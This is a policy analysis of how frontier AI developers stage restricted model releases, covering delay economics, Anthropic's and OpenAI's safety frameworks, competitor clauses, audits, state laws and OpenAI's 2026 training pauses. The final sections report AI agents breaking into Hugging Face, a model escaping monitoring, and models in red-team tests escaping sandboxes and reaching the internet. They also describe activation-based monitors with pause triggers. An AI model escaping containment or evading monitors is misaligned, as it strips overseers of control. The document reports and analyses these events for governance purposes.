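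The developer's payoff from a restricted stage of *W* weeks is defenders' welfare minus *c* × *W*, where *c* is the weekly cost of delay, so the best *W* shrinks as *c* rises. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate a best stage of 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix. With a single flaw, the median is 12 weeks. Anthropic's restricted stage before Fable 5 lasted nine weeks.

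This doesn't show that Anthropic released too early, because Landolt and colleagues did not measure *c*. They tried a range of values and chose 5% of the weekly damage from an unpatched flaw, one of the values for which the best restricted stage is longer than zero but shorter than the whole period. Their estimates of each AI model's hacking and patching skill came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Their analysis also leaves out rival developers, so attackers never get a comparable AI model from anyone else. If an open-weight model caught up after four months, roughly the last seven weeks of a 24-week stage would achieve nothing. The number of weeks is therefore less convincing than the general finding that anything that makes delay cheaper for the developer allows a longer restricted stage.

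### Google and Anthropic in 2022

Google had a chatbot model, LaMDA, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, but had not made it generally available. Staff soon asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean cited Google's size and the "reputational risk" of wrong answers. Dean said Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur.

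Google lost attention and some of its employees' confidence because of the delay. Mollman (2023) reported in March that employees were pressing Pichai about Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, after a "demoralizing" demonstration the month before. But caution about safety is only one explanation for Google's slow start. Google was protecting its reputation for accurate search results, and a chatbot might have drawn people away from the search pages where it sold advertising. OpenAI may also have made a more appealing product.

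Google also recovered from the technical setback. According to Qi, Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI in December 2025 because Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests. But Google could pay for years of catching up with money from its other businesses, which a start-up could not have done.

Anthropic made a more deliberate choice. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company, then roughly 50 people, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, and Amodei decided against releasing it. He later discussed the decision on investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He had worried that a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time for safety work. NDTV quotes him as calling the delay "very commercially expensive" and saying that Anthropic "probably ceded the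 lead on consumer AI". He thought the world probably gained a few months in return.

By waiting, Anthropic could have given anyone little more than a few extra months, since ChatGPT came out that autumn. The commercial loss is harder to judge, because Amodei's account of his own company's sacrifice came more than three years later and is good for its reputation. A company of 50 people might have struggled to serve a sudden rush of users, and nobody knows whether an early Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT.

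Anthropic still did well, and Fortune later described it as one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world, even though the public knew Claude less well than ChatGPT. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the first firm's lasting share, *k*, may have been larger for consumer chatbots than for business customers. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may therefore lose less by waiting than ChatGPT's example suggests.

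The two cases fit the economic models only loosely. In the models, developers know they are in a race and roughly what a launch is worth. In 2022, neither Google nor Anthropic could have known how many people wanted a chatbot. ChatGPT's success gave every developer a much better idea of what it might lose by waiting, which probably made later delays harder.

### Restricted models in 2026

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview under much easier conditions than it had faced in 2022. It already had paying customers and kept selling them its Opus models, including Opus 4.8, which it released during the restricted stage. It lost only the extra sales Mythos would have brought in and any customers who left for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's total revenue for those months could not show the size of that loss, because revenue could have risen strongly even as some customers left.

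Income from restricted access probably made up for little of the loss. Anthropic's partners first used Mythos Preview for free. It then cost two and a half times as much as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI later priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At that price, a restricted model would need 40% of the sales volume of a generally available one to earn as much. Fifty organisations, or even two hundred, are unlikely to use that much. Income from restricted access can therefore make waiting less expensive, but it matters less than sales of older models and would rarely be enough to turn the 3 in the worked example into a 7.

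A developer also loses few immediate sales by admitting users gradually if it lacks the computing power to serve many more. OpenAI was in this position in September, when demand for Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. Such a developer may still feel pressure to show that it has not fallen behind. Constellation Research noted that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals before Astra, which may help explain why it widened access within days.

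A start-up with one product and little money, by contrast, has no older model to sell while it waits. If governments or customers want such a company to hold back a dangerous model, they may have to pay for restricted use of it or make sure the company's rivals wait too.

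## What keeps a long-term plan relevant and believable

A developer that is able to wait still needs a plan that is relevant and believable after a rival catches up. The plan is relevant if its stages still change what attackers and defenders can do. It is believable if others expect the developer to follow it even when doing so puts the developer at a disadvantage. A sincere promise to hold a model back for two years may achieve nothing after month five if a rival has caught up by then. A plan that lets the developer do whatever seems best at the time will always fit the circumstances, but nobody can rely on it.

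### Dates and release triggers

The simplest plan is to open each stage on a fixed date. Anyone can see whether the developer kept its word, and defenders can schedule their work around the dates. But the developer has to pick the dates before it knows how long its lead will last or when its safeguards will be ready.

The alternative is a release trigger, a stated condition that must hold before the next stage begins. A developer can tie the trigger to its own safeguards, rivals' releases, or the repairs defenders have made.

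Anthropic and OpenAI both waited for safeguards in 2026, but neither published the standard those safeguards had to meet. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI already chooses a way to measure each safeguard and sets an internal "efficacy threshold" for it. If the company published those thresholds before testing, outsiders could tell whether a model had met them or the company had launched it anyway.

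OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a similar condition for training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard "an aspirational north star", so it is too loose to serve as a trigger yet.

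A plan that ties wider release to rivals' progress needs to define exactly what counts as matching the model. Suppose Anthropic had promised in April to widen access to Mythos Preview once an open-weight model equalled it. That condition would have been met in July under one of the tests described earlier, but still unmet in October under another. A developer that doesn't specify the test in advance can later choose whichever result suits it.

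Triggers based on defenders' progress are attractive because they measure what the delay is for, but they may never fire. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported about 650 open-source flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. If both rates continued, the patched share of all reported flaws would level off at about

100 / 650 = 15%.

A plan that waited for maintainers to patch half of the flaws would never end. It needs a backstop date or a narrower target, such as patching the most serious flaws known when the stage began.

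### A rival launches halfway through

Developers must also decide whether to judge a model by its absolute capability or by the risk it adds to what is already available. OpenAI's Critical level is absolute, so Astra reached it regardless of what other companies were selling. An added-risk trigger instead depends on how many more people could do harm if the developer released its model too.

Suppose a developer plans a six-month restricted stage, and a rival releases an equally capable model after three months. Of the attackers who want the capability, a share *b* can get it from the rival's model and a share *a* could get it from the developer's. If success with one model is independent of success with the other, the developer's release adds

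*a* × (1 − *b*)

to the share of attackers who succeed. The table assumes that the developer's filters stop 90% of attackers, so *a* is 0.1 with filters and 1 without them.

| Rival's model | Attackers who already succeed | Added by release with filters | Added by release without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, strong safeguards | 10% | 9 points | 90 points |
| Hosted, weak safeguards | 80% | 2 points | 20 points |
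| Open-weight | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

A plan with a fixed date keeps the model restricted for another three months in every row, and so does a plan that waits for the filters to stop 90% of attackers, if they aren't ready sooner. Under a plan that allows release when the added risk is below 5 points, the decision depends on the rival. The developer keeps waiting if the rival has strong safeguards, releases with filters if the rival's safeguards are weak, and may release without filters if the rival has published its weights.

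The added-risk plan is therefore most relevant after a rival's launch, because it doesn't require the developer to withhold something that attackers already have. But under this plan, a rival's recklessness justifies more releases. The plan also doesn't account for the total risk from all releases. Suppose seven developers without such a rule each release a model whose filters stop 90% of attackers. If attackers' chances against each model are independent, about 52% of them can get past at least one set of filters, yet an eighth release adds only 4.8 points and passes the added-risk test. In practice, someone who can defeat one filter can probably defeat others, so later releases would add even less.

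An absolute trigger, which depends only on the developer's own safeguards, avoids this drift. But once a rival has released a comparable open-weight model, it mostly inconveniences honest customers. A sensible plan can combine absolute and relative triggers. Before the rival's launch, the developer releases the model to the public only when its own safeguards are ready. Afterwards, it may shorten the limited-release stage, but it keeps a minimum set of safeguards whatever rivals do.

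The rival's launch should also change who gets restricted access. Attackers can now try the rival's model, while defenders without that access may have no equally good model that will do security work for them. The developer can admit more vetted defenders the same day, without waiting for the filters for its public release to be ready. This helps even if the rival's safeguards turn out to be strong.

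### Weaker models and the right to revise

A developer can make a long stage easier to bear by releasing weaker models in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. This works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. A model can be weaker overall and still exceed the relevant cybersecurity threshold, so each needs its own tests.

Planners cannot foresee every launch, so a credible plan also states who may change it and on what grounds. METR lists rules for updating a policy among the *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up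 to elect a majority of the board.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog and commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a change can take effect without advance notice. A stronger rule would require a delay, for example 30 days, between announcing a weaker requirement and using it, and would not apply the weaker requirement to models already in a restricted stage. This would make it harder for a developer to loosen a rule in response to a rival's launch and justify the change by saying the old rule was too strict. The developer could keep an emergency exception that needs the board's approval.

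The reasons for revising a plan matter as much as the procedure for revising it. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to reach them. This standard is useful, but the company applies it to goals it calls public aims rather than hard commitments.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI's appears in a section of the Preparedness Framework called "Marginal risk". It covers the release, by another developer, of a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

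- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match rivals, and the public notice is especially useful. A company that has to announce lower safeguards risks bad publicity, and critics can challenge its evidence soon after the announcement.

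However, open-weight models weaken two of the conditions. In the table above, releasing a model with or without filters adds no risk once an equivalent open-weight model exists, so the condition on overall risk no longer constrains the developer. Staying more protective than a rival with no working safeguards is also easy, because any filter is enough. Only the duty to acknowledge the change would still constrain the developer much.

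OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Another part of the framework requires the Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That baseline includes rivals' models and public evidence of how well they are protected. The group could approve weaker safeguards because the baseline had risen, and OpenAI could report only that the safeguards were sufficient. The procedure doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge that a competitor influenced the decision, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

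The clause probably did not apply to Astra. When OpenAI launched Astra, no open-weight model had matched its cyber abilities, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. The launch is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do when a rival publishes such a model.

Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and the company was still working on new rules in late September. The rewrite was overdue by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. It had also set itself a rule to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where that work met a new, stricter security standard, which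 may satisfy the rule, but it had not published a Critical standard in advance for anyone to check this against.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic's competitor provisions have changed more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

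On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report. Its stronger requirements, such as security that could resist a well-resourced state, are now recommendations to the industry.

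Anthropic will accept stricter duties only in certain circumstances, listed in an appendix on competitors:

| Circumstance | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
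| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. The two promises to delay therefore don't cover a model that is dangerous only in cybersecurity. The February version also removed references to cyber operations, so Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview at its own discretion rather than under its framework.

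Even for highly capable models, the promise to delay when in the lead would rarely apply for long. Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed-model rival in writing exploits was at most about five months, so if "soon" means six months, that lead would never have triggered the promise. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the circumstances applies.

If neither company can find out what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's appendix requires no delay. OpenAI's safeguards start high, and the company must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering them. Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only when it has strong evidence about its rivals. However, Anthropic's minimum protections are stronger, because its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse do not depend on rivals.

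### Reasons and criticisms

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the firms with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

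Risk reports also give Anthropic less reason to understate its models' risks. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into expensive security work or a pause, so it had an incentive to find that its models were below the threshold. With risk reports, it can admit that a risk is high and still proceed.

The timing gives critics some support. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its next threshold for automated research. It published a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 the same day, although it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold and the attached duty to make a case that Anthropic had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already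 done some of the work the old rule would have required, but the new policy removed the obligation to do it again.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the revision as the end of hard commitments. He thinks Anthropic will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but later viewed the revision more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would break. They still worry that the company evaluates its own work and that others will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

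The old pledge gave outsiders too much confidence, because its exception covered the most likely reason for breaking it. But since it was public, staff, journalists and lawmakers could cite it. Breaking it would have caused a scandal, whereas the new policy permits proceeding after an alarming risk report.

Anthropic has since been more cautious than its written policy. On 2 April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and five days later it announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview. This one decision is better evidence of the company's intentions than a conditional promise, but it does not bind future leaders.

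Anthropic also revised the policy four times between late February and early July, and two of those revisions changed how it defines the acceleration of AI research. Under the July version, a model would not count as highly capable if overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's explanation, that it wants to detect a runaway acceleration, is reasonable. But the definition determines whether Anthropic must ever delay, and that question is no longer remote, because METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is close to the policy's threshold, although METR used its own baseline.

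### Google DeepMind and the case for conditional promises

Google DeepMind's text is vaguer about rivals. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended some protections for the whole industry, because they help society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no conditions comparable to OpenAI's for giving public notice or staying stricter than a rival. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. This is an advance, but the possible dependence on other developers makes it hard to predict what the company would do under pressure.

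The argument for such conditions is that they make promises easier to keep. In the earlier payoff example, a developer that waits while its rival releases gets 3 instead of 6. Few companies will promise to accept that for long, and investors would not believe them if they did. With a competitor clause, the developer can promise to wait only while its rivals wait, so its loss ends soon after one defects. The clause may also discourage defection, because a rival that expects others to respond quickly has less to gain by releasing first.

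But that response works only if it hurts the rival more than it hurts everyone else. Suppose four developers have safeguards that stop 95%, 90%, 85% and 20% of attackers. The first three have a clause that lets them go just below their usual standard whenever another developer is worse, and the fourth has promised nothing. The fourth can then gradually pull the others down towards its own standard, even though none of them has to behave worse than its competitors.

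Companies also decide for themselves whether the trigger has been met, when they have a strong commercial reason to see a rival as careless. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which helps, but it doesn't specify who must be convinced. A better clause would name an outside evaluator to confirm that the rival's model is equally capable and less protected. It would also expire if the rival improved its safeguards, because nobody has a reason to return to the old standard if conditions can only be loosened.

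The clauses are therefore defensible when they shorten a delay that no longer works, but much less so when they remove protections. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one, ending the restriction adds little risk. Dropping the filters as well reduces some false alarms, but it gives a well-supported, easy-to-use product to people who lack the skill or computers to run the open model.

### Outside audits

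Even when a clause sets out what a developer may do, others still need to find out what it has done. Independent auditors can help if they see the evidence, report in time, and are free to publish unfavorable findings.

Current practice does not give outside evaluators enough freedom to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a version without the usual guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning, which is more than most outsiders get. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report, so readers cannot know what the report would have contained without that approval. METR at least disclosed the arrangement at the top of the report.

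OpenAI went further in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on the company's premises. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication. An assessor on site could confirm that a training run had stopped, which no test of a finished model can do. The pilot is too new to have a track record, and OpenAI chose the assessors.

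Anthropic's rules for reviewers protect their independence well. Reviewing organisations may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like it. They may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers and has been able to request a review itself.

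The weakness is that a full review is seldom compulsory. Anthropic must arrange one only if the trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters to the overall judgement. Reviewers then get 30 days, and the company may decide before they finish. A separate annual audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

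Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could fill part of this gap. To inform release timing, they would need to answer a narrow question before launch, such as whether the safeguards had met the pass mark the developer announced. A yes or no then would support a plan better than a long report published two months later.

### Laws that bind a firm to its framework

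Laws can impose fines on developers that break their commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

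New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has no track record yet because it takes effect in January 2027.

These laws hold each company to commitments it writes itself, and companies have responded by writing separate documents for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework, with its Critical level and competitor clause, remains OpenAI's own statement of practice. Anthropic also keeps its legal duties in compliance documents outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could therefore weaken its better-known commitments without breaking the ones it has filed with the state.

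OpenAI's legal document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model's remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, the document bars OpenAI from releasing it until the company has added enough protection. The mitigation rules contain no exception for careless competitors. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and the document doesn't explicitly require a halt at its highest cyber tier, even though that tier closely matches the definition of Critical.

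Vague wording makes a plan harder to enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The relevant table in the Preparedness Framework lists the protections without that limit, but the description of the risk beside them mentions long-range autonomy, so both sides could cite the table in their support.

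The fines are also small. OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan costs $200 a month, so 5,000 subscribers pay $1 million a month. A company deciding whether to launch a major model early would hardly notice the penalty. The law is more valuable because it lets officials investigate, protects employees who report a danger, and makes a false safety claim a legal problem as well as an embarrassment.

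Lawmakers could strengthen the link to release plans without setting dates themselves. They could require a developer to file its triggers before a restricted stage begins, and to give notice before weakening them rather than up to 30 days afterwards. They could also scale the fine to the revenue from the release.

### Boards, trusts and employees

A company can also give some of its own people the power to veto a decision to proceed. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a risk report together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals make Anthropic's own contribution to risk small. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and seek regulation.

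An extra check is sensible here, because this is where commercial pressure and self-justification are most likely to occur together. But the trust has less power over the policy itself, because the board only has to consult it before changing the rules, including the rule that gives the trust a veto. The trust's influence over those changes then depends on the directors it has chosen.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without its employees and main investor. A board that wants to hold back a popular model would need to explain its decision better and prepare its staff for it.

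Employees can also make a promise more believable, because they see what outsiders cannot. Anthropic runs an anonymous channel for reporting violations and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received these reports, but the company narrowed the circulation, citing sensitive information and its growth. Two hundred people can still expose a serious misstatement, though the smaller group will include fewer specialists in any one danger.

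A framework also needs people to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, weeks before Astra came close to the Critical level. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can compare the company's job titles and publications, but they can't reliably tell whether the same number of people still do the work with the same authority. A developer could settle such disputes by reporting how many staff and how much computing power it assigns to its framework. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

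### Patient money and Safe Superintelligence

Investors can make waiting easier or harder. A listed company has to explain its results every quarter, and its managers can see from the share price each day whether investors think it has fallen behind. This pressure can push it to launch early, but investors also dislike visible mistakes. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023 after promotional material for its rushed chatbot Bard contained a factual error. Investors therefore punish some kinds of haste, but they are less likely to punish harm that appears months later or falls on people who are not customers.

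Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its founders argued that this would protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial demands. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. By April 2025, investors had reportedly put in about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion.

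The plan was unusually easy to check, because releasing any product would break it. It also meant SSI had no customers to lose. But SSI has no income from older models or users with restricted access while it waits, so its investors have to fund the whole delay. The company also has to keep staff who could work for companies with products and far more computing power. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

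The plan has a bigger problem with relevance. If another company builds superintelligence first, SSI's restraint will not have kept the technology from anyone. If SSI succeeds, people outside the company will encounter its most powerful system without having learned from weaker ones.

Sutskever acknowledged much of this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He still saw merit in staying out of daily market competition, but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see its effects. Even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually. SSI had no product then, and he left open what it would release first.

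Sutskever's doubts are to his credit, and they show the limits of patient funding. The money gave SSI time to do research without a sales target, but Sutskever still couldn't know whether the original plan would make sense when the time came. Investors who accept one change for good reasons will also find it harder to resist a later one made for bad reasons. A company in this position could still plan to wait while publishing what evidence would lead it to release something early.

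### OpenAI's August pause

Promises are easy to make, so outsiders learn more from what a developer gives up. Economists call an action a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that someone without the claimed intention would be less likely to make. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is one of the few cases in which a leading developer slowed its own training and explained its reasons in detail.

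After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored some of this work quickly and reviewed the rest job by job. The company said the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

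It also set up a pause trigger for future training. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much more specific than a promise to pause when risks become too high.

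How much the pause reveals depends on what a less careful company would have done. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that OpenAI would put safety first under competitive pressure. A company like that might stop for two weeks after such an incident with a probability of 90%. But a company that cared mainly about profit might do so with a probability of 60%, because it too would need to protect its systems and reassure customers. The observer's estimate should then rise only to

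(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

Keeping the largest run on hold while collecting more evidence of good behaviour is harder to explain as damage control, because it delayed future models for reasons beyond repairing the breach. If the careful company would do that 70% of the time and the other company 20%, the estimate rises further, to 84%. The percentages are invented, but the longer hold is the more persuasive part because a careful company is much more likely to do it.

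OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all training and use involving tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the escaped model was unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. A company interested only in its image would have had little reason to admit this.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, and everyone could see when Astra came out, but no outsider could verify which runs had stopped, how much computing power sat unused, or whether OpenAI had moved it to other work. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that some Astra training met its new standards and that many other Astra jobs were still paused, but it gave no figures. How much OpenAI lost by pausing is just as uncertain, since it did not say how much sooner it would have released Astra, and its customers could still use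 GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also paused before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. A developer that stops after its own accident may behave differently when a competitor launches a better model and customers start to leave, which is the real test of a release plan.

OpenAI's second pause in training was better evidence that the company was willing to stop than that it could fix the problem. In August, it had designed new controls to prevent a single compromised job from reaching the internet by itself. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had resumed by late October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A second pause within a few months makes it less likely that the first was only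 for show.

Before restarting, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models had escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated. The outside assessors who began work in November could observe a future pause from inside the company. If OpenAI lets them publish when a run stopped, what conditions it had to meet before restarting, and whether it did, others will not have to rely on the company's own account.
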